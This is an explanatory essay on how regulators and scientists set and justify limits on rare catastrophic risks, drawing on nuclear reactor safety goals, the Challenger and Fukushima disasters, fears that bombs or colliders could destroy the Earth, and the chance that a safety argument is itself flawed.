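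Under the NRC's numerical objectives, the risk of early death from a reactor accident for an average person living within a mile of a plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk of accidental death from all other causes. Within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. At American death rates, these limits are about 5 in 10 million and 2 in a million a year. Many in the industry had argued for 1% rather than 0.1%. In 1990 the NRC added a benchmark of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year for serious damage to the reactor core.

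The NRC decided to compare mean estimates with the objectives, reasoning that analysts customarily use means to weigh costs against benefits and that the mean is the right figure for comparing one risk of death with another. It also asked for studies of which assumptions most affected the result, because a mean doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is. Using the mean instead of the median can change whether an estimate meets a benchmark. The Reactor Safety Study's median of 1 in 20,000 is half the core-damage benchmark. With an error factor of five, the mean is also below the benchmark, but with an error factor of 30 it is about four times the benchmark.

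In 1980 the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards proposed a trial scheme that would count large accidents more heavily. It raised the number of deaths in an accident to the power 1.2, so an accident that killed 1,000 people would count as about 4,000 deaths. The NRC asked for public comments on the idea, but its 1986 statement contains no such penalty. The objectives do not even give proportional weight to the number of people at risk, because they concern the risk to an average neighbour. If two identical reactors give each neighbour the same risk, both pass or both fail, even if one has a hundred times as many neighbours.

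The objectives also leave out harm other than death. The NRC (1998) cited Chernobyl as evidence that environmental damage can be one of a severe accident's main effects on society. It also noted that the objectives use annual averages, which can hide short periods of much higher risk, such as when operators lower the cooling water for maintenance. If a plant's annualized risk of core damage is 1 in 100,000 for 51 weeks and a hundred times higher for the remaining week, its average for the year is about 3 in 100,000. That is well below the benchmark, but the risk during that one week is ten times the benchmark.

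*Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2001), by the NRC's head of operations, recommended a revised version of the agency's safety goal policy, but the numerical objectives of 1986 stayed in place. More recent pressure for change concerns the risk estimates rather than these objectives. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to overhaul its regulations by November 2026 and to reconsider its reliance on the assumption that cancer risk is proportional to radiation dose, however small the dose. If the NRC adopted a model that predicts fewer cancers at low doses, every plant's calculated cancer risk would fall, and its margin below the cancer objective would grow without any change to its equipment.

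### How engineers put confidence into a margin

A regulator can also require confidence in a particular safety system. American rules require the metal tubes that hold a reactor's fuel to stay at or below 2,200°F (1,204°C) after a loss of cooling water. Engineers once had to show this using prescribed pessimistic assumptions. Since 1988 they have been able to use realistic computer models if they account for the uncertainty.

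They often follow the 95/95 rule, which asks for 95% confidence, in the classical statistical sense, that at least 95% of the model's possible results are within the limit. Running the model 59 times is enough:

1. For each run, the engineers draw a random value for every uncertain input, such as the size of the leak, and calculate the highest fuel temperature.
2. Each run has a 95% chance of giving a temperature below the true 95th percentile of the model's results.
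3. The chance that all 59 runs do so is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%.
4. The highest of the 59 temperatures is therefore at or above the 95th percentile with a confidence of 1 − 0.95⁵⁹, or about 95.2%.

The design passes if the highest temperature is below 2,200°F. With 58 runs, the confidence would be just under 95%. The number of runs needed is the same for five uncertain inputs or 50, and the engineers don't have to assume that the results follow a bell curve or any other shape.

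Requiring this much confidence can reject designs that meet the rule. A design with a 1% chance of exceeding the limit, a fifth of what the rule allows, fails the test 45% of the time, because one run above the limit out of 59 is enough to fail it. If the engineers run the model 93 times, they can use the second-highest temperature instead of the highest with the same 95% confidence. The same design then fails only 24% of the time, because the extra runs give the engineers more information and they need less margin.

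More runs cannot correct an error in the model, such as leaving out a way for cooling water to escape, because every run repeats it. The rule mainly deals with uncertainty about the model's parameters, so the 95% is not the probability that the real fuel will stay cool enough.

Earthquake engineers use a similar standard for the strength of equipment. They look for the level of shaking at which they have 95% confidence that the chance of failure is at most 5%. The usual formula is

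capacity = median strength × exp[−1.645(β_R + β_U)],

where β_R measures chance variation, such as differences between earthquakes of the same strength, and β_U measures lack of knowledge about the equipment. (Both are standard deviations on a logarithmic scale.) Suppose a pump's median strength is 1 g, so engineers think it as likely as not to fail when the ground shakes with an acceleration equal to gravity. With β_R = 0.25 and β_U = 0.35, its capacity for safety purposes is 0.37 g. If tests reduce β_U to 0.15 and leave the median unchanged, the capacity rises to 0.52 g, although nobody has strengthened the pump.

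For new reactor designs, the NRC also expects the whole plant to meet this standard at 1.67 times the shaking of its design earthquake. The confidence requirement covers uncertainty about the strength of the equipment, while the factor of 1.67 covers earthquakes stronger than the one the designers assumed, so the two do not simply count the same uncertainty twice.

### Defence in depth

An engineer who knows that a pump's strength is uncertain can test the pump or allow a margin. Nuclear engineers protect against errors that nobody has noticed through defence in depth, a series of protections that should not all fail for the same reason. Metal tubes hold the fuel, a steel vessel and its pipes hold the cooling water, a containment building surrounds them, and emergency plans cover the surrounding area. An advisory committee letter published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission traces this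 approach to the 1950s and 1960s, when industry and regulators recognised that they were very uncertain about the consequences of accidents. They tried to prevent accidents and to limit the harm from any that happened.

A reactor's containment building can work even if nobody correctly predicted how the core would melt, whereas a safety margin on one component protects only against failures of that component. At Three Mile Island, the containment building kept in most of the radioactive material although the operators had not understood what was happening.

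Layers of protection are much less effective if they can fail from the same cause. Suppose each of two barriers fails once in 1,000 accidents. If they fail independently, both fail once in a million accidents. If one in ten failures of the first barrier has a cause that also disables the second, both fail about once in 10,000, a hundred times as often. Adding a third barrier that the same cause would disable would hardly help.

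Defence in depth includes no rule for when to stop adding layers. An unknown error could always defeat the existing ones, so someone who relied on this argument alone could always demand another. Probabilities help regulators see which layers matter and which add little. In a policy notice in the Federal Register (1995), the NRC treated probabilistic methods as a complement to traditional engineering rules rather than a replacement. This division seems right, since calculated probabilities are most useful for failures that analysts know about.

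### Rival assessments of gas terminals

In the 1970s, companies wanted to build coastal terminals for liquefied natural gas, which can spread as a flammable cloud if it spills. *The Risk Analysis Controversy* (Kunreuther and Ley, 1982) describes Christoph Mandl and John Lathrop's comparison of several risk assessments for these terminals. The experts had not agreed on what to measure. Some estimated the probability of an accident without mentioning its consequences, while others described the worst credible accident but gave no probability for it.

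A hypothetical terminal shows how much such reports could differ. Suppose a large spill has a probability of 1 in 100,000 a year. It would usually kill ten people, but there is a 1% chance that the cloud would drift over a town and kill 5,000. One consultant reports a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, another reports 5,000 possible deaths, and a third reports 0.0006 expected deaths a year. All three are right, but a reader would probably find the first and third reassuring and the second alarming.

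Experts who used the same definition could still disagree because they made different assumptions about how to estimate probabilities and consequences. Kunreuther and Ley add that consultants may tell their clients what they want to hear. Joanne Linnerooth, who studied the choice of a terminal site in California, found that the parties used risk assessments to support their arguments. The range of estimates in rival reports is therefore a poor guide to the real uncertainty, since it may reflect different definitions or different clients, and experts who share a mistaken assumption will agree.

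A wider margin would not have settled these disputes, since a tenfold margin on a probability cannot be compared with a tenfold margin on the size of the worst accident. Better modelling would have helped if the experts had first agreed to report the same quantities, with ranges, and published their assumptions. A different design, such as a site far from any town, could have made the dispute over the probability of a spill less important, because the drifting cloud would kill far fewer people.

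### The space shuttle

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, on the programme's 25th flight, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the investigating commission, wrote an appendix to its report about how reliable people at NASA had thought the shuttle was. Working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight. Managers put it at 1 in 100,000, or one expected loss in almost 300 years of daily launches.

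The managers' figure would have been hard to defend even before the accident. A safety officer had studied nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights and found 121 failures, about 1 in 24. Feynman thought that better technology and special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. He also quoted the argument, from a NASA document, that the shuttle's probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0" because it carried people. Carrying people is a reason to set a strict limit on risk, but it is not evidence that the shuttle met that limit.

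A decision-maker who gave a 10% probability to the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 per flight, and 90% to the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000, would have had a mean estimate of about 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the managers' figure. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, which favours the engineers' figure. The probability of at least two losses in that many flights is about 39% if the engineers were right, but about one in a million if the managers were.

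Hot gas escaped through a joint in one of *Challenger*'s booster rockets that rubber O-rings should have sealed. On earlier flights, gas had eroded some O-rings, in one case by a third of the radius. Tests had shown that a ring would still seal until the damage was about three times as deep, so NASA officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings were not designed to erode at all. If a beam in a bridge cracks a third of the way through under a normal load, the bridge does not have a safety factor of three. The crack shows that the engineers have misunderstood something, and they don't know how deep the next one will be.

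A wider margin on the managers' estimate of shuttle risk would not have saved the Challenger crew, because even a hundredfold increase would have left it ten times lower than the engineers' figure. A margin on temperature would have helped. The air was about 36°F (2°C) at launch, and the coldest previous launch had been at 53°F (12°C). Engineers at the company that made the boosters had advised against flying below that temperature because cold rubber seals poorly. Better modelling could have supported their advice, but they already had enough evidence to delay the launch.

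NASA later redesigned the joint, adding a third O-ring and heaters, which addressed one possible cause of disaster. In 2003 a piece of insulating foam damaged the wing of *Columbia*, and the shuttle broke up as it returned to Earth. A crew escape system might have protected against more kinds of failure than a better seal could, although it would have added weight and could not have helped in every accident.

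### The tsunami at Fukushima

The Reactor Safety Study dealt with tidal waves in a few sentences. Rasmussen's team judged the risk negligible because plants on the coast had to withstand the largest waves "that can be expected". This reasoning assumes that engineers know how large a wave to expect.

The designers of the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan originally allowed for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, based on a wave from Chile in 1960. In 2002 the plant's owner, TEPCO, raised the figure to 5.7 metres, using a method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers. That year, a government research body warned that a very large earthquake could happen anywhere along the offshore trench. In 2008, TEPCO's engineers calculated that such an earthquake could produce a wave of up to 15.7 metres at the site. The company asked the society to study the question further and did not build new defences in the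 meantime.

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and the emergency diesel generators started. Less than an hour later, a tsunami of about 14 to 15 metres flooded the site, where four of the six reactors stood on ground 10 metres above the sea. The water disabled generators and electrical equipment, much of it in basements, and only one of the plant's 13 emergency generators kept supplying power. Three reactor cores melted. Having many generators gave less protection than it appeared to, because one flood could stop almost all of them.

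A modest margin on the assumed wave height of 5.7 metres would not have kept the water out. Even a wall twice that height would have been too low, since it needed to be more than two and a half times as high. The damage also did not increase gradually with wave height. A wave just below the level of the buildings would have left most of the equipment working, while one a few metres higher disabled it. When a small increase in the hazard causes a large increase in harm, a margin helps little unless it extends beyond the level at which that increase occurs.

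Better modelling would have helped only if TEPCO had acted on it. A model based on the assumptions behind the 5.7-metre tsunami estimate could have passed a 95/95 test and still been wrong, because the uncertainty was about where large earthquakes could happen. The 2008 calculation used a different assumption and came close to the tsunami's actual height. Even a 10% probability that this calculation was right would have been a strong reason to protect the generators while experts continued to debate it.

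A different design would have been the most reliable remedy. The generator that survived was air-cooled and stood with its electrical equipment on higher ground beside the sixth reactor, and its power helped operators keep the fifth and sixth reactors cool. Watertight rooms, or spare generators and switchgear uphill, would have cost much less than a sea wall and would have worked whether the wave was 8 metres high or 15, so designers would not have needed to know which to expect.

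## The disputes over atmospheric ignition and particle colliders

The safety of an experiment that might destroy the Earth depends entirely on the argument that the disaster will not happen. An engineer can put a spare generator uphill in case the sea rises higher than expected, but no similar precaution can protect against an error in this argument. Physicists have had to judge such arguments since the 1940s, first for atomic bombs and later for particle colliders.

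### Whether an atomic bomb could ignite the air

During the American project to build the first atomic bombs, the physicist Edward Teller feared that an explosion might be hot enough to start runaway nuclear fusion in the atmosphere. He took the idea to colleagues, including Hans Bethe, who headed the project's theoretical division, according to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. In 1946, the year after the first test, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the reasons why it could not happen:

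1. They looked for the most dangerous reaction and chose the fusion of two nitrogen nuclei, because the other common nuclei in air would release little energy.
2. They assumed that nitrogen nuclei react almost whenever they collide, and that the energy stays where the reaction releases it. Both assumptions exaggerate the danger.
3. They calculated how fast the heated air would lose energy, mainly as radiation from its electrons, which escapes because air is transparent to it.
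4. They divided the rate of loss by the rate of gain and called the result the "safety factor". If it is above one, the reaction loses energy faster than it produces it and dies out.

The factor was above one at every temperature but fell below three at around 100 billion degrees. Only a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres could heat enough air to such temperatures, according to the abstract quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. Even then, the electrons would lose further energy to light, which would stop the reaction.

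A safety factor of two means that, if the assumptions are right, the air would lose energy twice as fast as the reaction supplied it. Converting that factor into a probability requires an estimate of how wrong the calculation might be. Suppose a physicist's median estimate of the factor is two, with a lognormal distribution around it. If the error factor is 1.5, there is about a 1 in 400 chance that the true value is below one and that air at that temperature would burn. If the error factor is three, the chance is about 15%. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller gave no such distribution, but they exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure, so the true factor was probably well above the one they calculated.

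They were less sure that their model had the right structure. They allowed a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way, and wanted further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2003) finds their case convincing but points out that it gives no basis for a risk estimate.

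Arthur Compton, another senior physicist on the project, gave a number anyway. In an interview that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959, he reportedly said that he would have stopped the bomb tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that calculations had put the risk slightly lower. When Kent asked Bethe about this in 2000, Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made up the figure "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large".

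Bethe's reply rules out three in a million as an estimate of the risk, but not as a limit on acceptable risk. Kent infers that Compton, who never corrected the interview, considered such a risk borderline acceptable for the sake of the Allied war effort. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths. In 2025, the physicist Max Tegmark cited the three-in-a-million figure when he urged AI companies to calculate the probability of losing control of their systems.

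### The strangelet scare

In July 1999 Scientific American printed a letter from a reader who feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a new machine at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, might create a black hole. The collider would smash gold nuclei together at record energies. In his published reply, the physicist Frank Wilczek dismissed black holes but mentioned a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" that the collider might make particles called strangelets, as *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts. He added that a strangelet disaster was "not plausible". Newspapers still took up the story, and Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the danger.

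The protons and neutrons in ordinary nuclei consist of two kinds of quark, "up" and "down". A strangelet would also contain many "strange" quarks, and some theorists think that such matter could be more stable than ordinary nuclei. A positively charged strangelet would repel nuclei and be harmless, but a negatively charged one would attract nuclei, absorb them and grow. *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (1999), by Dar, De Rújula and Heinz at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, describes how such a strangelet might sink to the centre of the Earth and consume the planet, leaving a ball about 100 metres in radius.

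This could happen only if strange matter were stable in bulk, small lumps of it survived long enough to start growing, their preferred charge were negative, and the collider produced one. The Brookhaven panel considered each condition unlikely. Strangelets are cold compared with the collisions, so making one would be like producing an ice cube in a furnace. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, the panel's revised report by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, estimates that it would take about 10⁴⁶ collisions to make one typical dangerous strangelet. The collider would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in its planned ten years, so the probability of making one would be about 2 × 10⁻³⁵.

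That figure depends on the theory being right. Two other physicists, Glashow and Wilson, wrote in *Nature* that repeating the word "unlikely" was not enough to calm fears of total disaster. Both groups therefore also looked for evidence that depended less on theory.

### Risk bounds from the Moon and the stars

Cosmic rays include heavy nuclei, some of them with as much energy as the nuclei at Brookhaven, and they have been hitting the Moon for about five billion years. If such collisions often made dangerous strangelets, the Moon would no longer be there. Jaffe and colleagues turned its survival into a risk bound. In their calculation for iron nuclei at Brookhaven's energy:

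1. About 2 × 10²² cosmic-ray iron nuclei have hit iron nuclei on the Moon with enough energy.
2. A strangelet made this way would usually be moving fast and would break up before it came to rest, so they counted only one collision in a million. That leaves 2 × 10¹⁶.
3. Since the Moon has survived, the probability of making a dangerous strangelet in one collision is probably no more than about 1 in 2 × 10¹⁶.
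4. With 2 × 10¹¹ collisions planned at Brookhaven, the risk over ten years is at most about 1 in 100,000.

The result depends heavily on which collisions on the Moon resemble those at Brookhaven:

| Collisions on the Moon | Number in 5 billion years | Number after allowing for break-up | Bound on the ten-year risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron with iron, lower energy | 10²⁸ | 10²² | 2 in 100 billion |
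| Gold with iron, lower energy | 10²³ | 10¹⁷ | 2 in 1 million |
| Iron with iron, Brookhaven's energy | 2 × 10²² | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Gold with iron, Brookhaven's energy | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10¹¹ | None |

"Gold" here includes other nuclei of similar weight. Jaffe and colleagues took the first row very seriously because they thought that strangelets were more likely to form at lower energies and that iron was a good enough substitute for gold. The last row, which is closest to the actual experiment, gives no bound.

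Each bound is the risk at which the Moon would have met one dangerous strangelet on average. At that risk, the Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving, so its survival is weak evidence against a risk that high. In classical statistics, bounds with 95% confidence would be three times higher.

Dar and colleagues noticed that the Moon's survival might not show that the collider was safe. The collider fires two beams at each other, so it might produce strangelets that are almost at rest. On the Moon, where a fast nucleus hits a stationary one, the same process would produce only fast strangelets, which would break up. They therefore considered head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space, which would leave slow strangelets drifting in the gas that forms new stars. A strangelet would destroy any star that contained it in something like a supernova. Astronomers see no more than about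 five supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy, and they assumed that strangelets could be causing at most half that number. This gave a probability of less than 10⁻¹⁹ per collision, or less than 2 in 100 million over the collider's ten years. If a strangelet would take up to a billion years to consume the Earth, the bound was 2 in 1 million.

These bounds also rest on theory about how strangelets would form, move and decay. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent (2000) argued that nobody can be more confident in a bound than in the assumptions behind it.

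### The reassurances that the Brookhaven panel withdrew

The panel's first report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Busza, Jaffe and colleagues, 1999), gave Moon bounds ten times higher than those in the table. According to Kent, it described bounds of 1 in 10,000 and 2 in 100,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". It also put the supernova bound "a factor of 10⁸ below the value required for the safety" of the collider. A risk 10⁸ times higher than that bound would make the destruction of the Earth almost certain within the ten years, so the panel had measured its margin from near-certain disaster instead of from any limit a regulator might accept.

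Kent later suggested how this could have happened. If a disaster at Brookhaven were almost certain, the Moon would have been exposed to about 10,000 dangerous strangelets, and its chance of surviving would be e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. The Moon's survival therefore rules out a near-certain disaster, but not a risk of 1 in 10,000, at which the Moon would have been exposed to only about one dangerous strangelet.

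After Kent's criticisms, the panel removed these descriptions. The original report had stated that the disasters were "firmly excluded by existing empirical evidence" as well as by theory, according to Physics Today's *Experts Dismiss Doomsday Scenarios for RHIC*. The revised report relied mainly on "compelling arguments based on well-established physical laws". The panel still expressed great confidence in the evidence from cosmic rays, but conceded that under worst-case assumptions observation alone could not provide a completely satisfactory bound. It also declined to say what level of risk would be acceptable.

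Dar and colleagues wrote that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". Kent told them in January 2000 that this misrepresented their result. If the risk equaled their bound, running RHIC for that long would have a 63% chance of destroying the Earth.

The public heard much less about the revision than about the first report. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Statement on Committee Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at Brookhaven Lab's RHIC* (1999) had announced there was no danger. In April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the first report. Kent believed the US government had approved the experiments partly because of that report, and he knew of no attempt to seek approval again.

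### Kent's argument for a limit of 10⁻¹⁵ a year

Kent accepted that the true risk might well be zero and did not try to judge the theoretical arguments. He asked whether the bounds alone justified going ahead, as both groups had first claimed.

He first treated an upper bound on the risk as if it were the risk itself. The evidence does not rule out a risk as high as the bound, so the bound alone justifies going ahead only if people would accept that much risk.

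Kent then multiplied the bounds by the world's population, about six billion. The supernova bound allows up to 120 expected deaths, and the weakest of the revised Moon bounds allows up to 60,000. Kent thought it obvious that no government would approve a physics experiment that was certain to kill 120 people, and guessed that most people would accept fewer than about ten deaths. He also assumed that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certainty of killing the expected number. That holds even without disaster aversion, as long as each death counts at least as much in a large toll as in a small one.

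Kent derived an acceptable limit from British policy on nuclear waste disposal. The National Radiological Protection Board required operators to keep reducing the risk of serious harm to health until it was below one in a million a year. The events in question would typically kill fewer than ten people. Kent took five as representative and concluded that the policy allowed at most a one-in-a-million yearly risk of killing five people. Killing six billion is about a billion times as bad, so the limit should be about a billion times lower, or 10⁻¹⁵ a year.

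Kent finally added future generations. If ten billion people are alive at any time, each lives for 100 years and humanity survives for another billion years, then 10¹⁷ people have yet to live. That is ten million times the present population, which lowers the limit to 10⁻²² a year. Kent called this calculation crude and acknowledged that many people would reject it, but noted that the same radiation policy protected people at any time in the future at least as much as people alive now.

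The supernova bound works out at 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year. That is two million times higher than Kent's limit for present lives alone.

### Whether radiation policy supports that limit

The radiation limit applies to the individuals most at risk, usually a group of a few to a few hundred people. Like the American numerical objectives for reactors, it does not depend on how many people share the risk. A one-in-a-million yearly risk of extinction would satisfy the limit, because each person on Earth would face a one-in-a-million risk. The nine orders of magnitude between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹⁵ come entirely from counting total deaths.

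Kent therefore has not shown that consistency with radiation policy requires a risk limit of 10⁻¹⁵. He still has a good reason to count total deaths, because a limit on individual risk alone would permit a single experiment to cause 6,000 expected deaths a year and a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction over a century.

Limits on societal risk are a better comparison because they take account of the number of deaths, although neither HSE nor the Dutch regulator had extinction in mind when setting them. HSE's limit for a major industrial site, extended to six billion deaths with a slope of 1, gives about 2 × 10⁻¹² a year, roughly 1,700 times looser than Kent's figure. The Dutch line, with its slope of 2, gives about 3 × 10⁻²³ a year, which is stricter than even his figure for future lives.

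Even so, the supernova bound is about 1,000 times the looser of these limits. Only the most favourable bound in the table, 2 × 10⁻¹² a year, comes close to meeting that limit. Kent's main conclusion, that the other bounds were not reassuring enough alone, therefore holds without the radiation comparison.

This doesn't show that the collider was too dangerous to run. If the theoretical arguments had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and the supernova bound held even if they were wrong, the ten-year risk would be at most 2 × 10⁻¹¹, or 0.12 expected deaths. But Kent warned that the two kinds of evidence are not independent. If physicists are wrong about whether strangelets can form, they may also be wrong about how strangelets would behave in space, and then the bound could fail too.

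### Objections to Kent's argument, and his replies

Some critics said that Kent had ignored the collider's benefits. He replied that those benefits would not have persuaded anyone to accept 120 certain deaths. He conceded that a risk limit of 10⁻¹⁵ might be too strict if the research had even a tiny chance of leading to a discovery that saved very many lives. A 1 in 10¹⁴ chance that the research would one day prevent human extinction would outweigh a 1 in 10¹⁵ chance of causing it. But nobody can estimate such chances, and the research might also have unforeseen harmful consequences. The public had heard that the risk was negligible, and Kent added that benefits could at most justify a risk, not make it negligible.

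Another objection was that limits this low would stop many activities besides collider experiments. Kent answered that regulators already used limits of one in a million, and he saw no obvious reason why they could not reach far lower figures for a specific route to disaster. At Brookhaven, more theoretical work and some cautious preliminary experiments could almost certainly have lowered the bounds. He thought physicists should accept that some experiments might still have to be delayed or abandoned. He would reconsider a strict policy if it proved impossible to apply consistently.

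The Brookhaven panel's own report contains an example that supports his position. Some physicists had speculated that a violent enough collision could make empty space collapse into a different state, destroying everything. Piet Hut and Martin Rees calculated in 1983 that about 10⁴⁷ comparable cosmic-ray collisions had taken place in the part of the universe from which their effects could have reached us. If that reasoning is sound, the ten-year risk at Brookhaven is below about 2 × 10⁻³⁶, well within even the limit of 10⁻²² a year.

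Others pointed out that individuals accept risks for pleasure, and that humanity might reasonably do the same. Kent granted that people value things other than lives, but he knew of no other value shared widely enough to base policy on.

Many of the people Kent spoke to favoured comparing the risk with larger ones that humanity already faces. An asteroid ten kilometres across hits the Earth about once in 100 million years, and might kill everyone. Officials at CERN and Brookhaven discussed this "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is below about one in a billion a year. The supernova bound is only about twice that threshold.

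Kent saw no reason why one high risk should excuse another that people could easily avoid. A company that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not defend itself by saying that far more die of natural causes. He also noted that asteroids may be avoidable, since scientists were already working on ways to deflect them. The test also doesn't limit the combined risk when more than one project relies on it. A thousand projects could each pass with a risk just under one in a billion and together create a yearly extinction risk of nearly one in a million.

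Álvaro de Rújula, who led the CERN panel, told New Scientist that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. Kent, however, used the product only as the highest expected death toll that the evidence from space had not ruled out, and the multiplication is correct for that purpose. It would be absurd as a forecast, because nobody had shown that the risk was anywhere near the bound, and the expected number of deaths may well have been zero. A critic could more reasonably share Hansson's doubt about using averages for a unique event, but would then need another way to decide whether 2 in 100 million was low enough.

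Kent wanted that decision made before anyone proposed a particular experiment, with advice from experts who had no stake in it. He also recommended assigning one team to argue that the experiment was safe and another to look for flaws in the argument. At Brookhaven, the panel delivered its first report on 28 September 1999, when the laboratory was already preparing the collider for use.

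## How much confidence a very low limit requires

Kent's limit for a collider was 10⁻¹⁵ a year, counting only people alive now. Any argument that an experiment meets such a limit may contain a mistake. If physicists calculate a risk of one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious error in their work, the error is a million times more likely than the disaster. The confidence that a low limit requires therefore depends on how often careful arguments are wrong, and on how likely a disaster would be if this argument were wrong.

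### Adding the chance of a flawed argument

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, combined these quantities in a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. If the catastrophe happens, the argument was either sound or flawed, so the total probability is the sum of the two cases:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A),

where P(X | A) means the probability of X if A is true. A safety report gives only P(X | A). Its authors can allow for the failure of one part of their argument, but to allow for the failure of the whole they would need another argument, which could fail in turn. Even if they conclude that a catastrophe is impossible, they have shown only that P(X | A) is zero.

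Suppose a safety report puts the risk at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so a reader gives it a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and thinks that a catastrophe would still have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if it were. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶,

or about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. The same two doubts have very different effects on other reported risks:

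| Risk according to the safety report | Probability after allowing for a flaw |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 2 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 million |
| Zero | 1 in 1 million |

However low the reported figure is, the reader's probability cannot fall below P(X | not A) × P(not A). If the physicists refined their estimate from one in a billion to one in a trillion, the reader's probability would fall by only 0.1%, but if they halved the chance of a flaw, it would fall by almost half.

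### Where arguments go wrong

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. This division includes errors in the background science and in arithmetic, which the usual division between parameter and model uncertainty leaves out. To estimate the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth, an astronomer starts with a theory of gravity, uses it to model particular bodies with given positions, speeds and masses, and then calculates their paths. The theory only has to be accurate enough for the purpose, as Newton's is for most asteroids. The model may fail because one of the masses is wrong or because it leaves out a planet that matters.

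The argument is sound if all three parts are adequate, so

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, if the theory is) × P(calculations correct).

With 99.9% confidence in the theory, 99% in the model and 99.9% in the calculations, P(A) is about 98.8%. Most of the doubt comes from the model, so checking the arithmetic again would barely reduce it.

Models have failed even when experts knew that the stakes were high. In the Castle Bravo test of 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb in the Pacific. Its designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it produced 15. They understood the relevant physics, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, a form of lithium in the bomb that turned out to supply most of the energy. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

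An inadequate theory can cause a much larger error. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. The true age is more than a hundred times his estimate. His theory left out the heat that radioactivity produces inside the Earth, which nobody yet knew about, so checking his arithmetic could not have revealed the error.

Calculation errors can stay hidden until conditions are extreme. A search routine in the standard libraries of the Java programming language had a bug that went unnoticed for nine years because it appeared only when a list was very large. Calculations about rare catastrophes also tend to use methods outside their tested range.

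To estimate how often such errors happen, Ord and colleagues collected figures from other fields:

| Kind of work | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Biomedical papers that journals retract | 0.006%, or an estimated 0.1% to 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones |
| Drug doses in hospitals | 1% to 2% |
| Statistical results in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* | 11% |
| Spreadsheets in everyday use | About 88% |

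"Probing the Improbable" concludes that 1 in 1,000 is a reasonable estimate of the chance of a mistake in a simple calculation, and that the chance of a serious flaw in a whole paper is often higher.

This evidence is indirect. Most of the errors in the two journals came from rounding or copying, and few would have changed a conclusion. A panel on the safety of a collider also probably checks its work more carefully than a typical biomedical author does. But journals retract only papers with conspicuous errors, so retractions understate the number of flawed papers. If every slip counts as a flaw, flaws are common but mostly harmless, and P(X | not A) is small, whereas flaws are rarer but more dangerous if only errors that destroy the argument count. Either definition works if the reader uses the same one for both the probability of a flaw and P(X | not A).

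Longer arguments have more room for error. Dar and colleagues' supernova argument, which bounds the risk from the Brookhaven collider at 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, has about 30 steps. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%, more than a million times the bound. The chance of error also grows with length in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) calculates that, in one fragment of a safety case, 95% confidence in the main claim requires about 99.3% confidence in each supporting claim. Seven independent supporting claims would require roughly that much confidence in each, and a full safety case has many more claims.

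### The flaw in the argument from survival

The Brookhaven panel relied partly on the fact that cosmic rays had not already caused a disaster. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, found a gap in this reasoning. If empty space collapsed so often that a typical region of the universe lasted only 10,000 years, almost every old planet would be gone, but any observers would be on one of the few that survived. Observers would see a long history of safety on their own planet whether collapses were common or rare, so the Earth's survival cannot show that collapses are rare.

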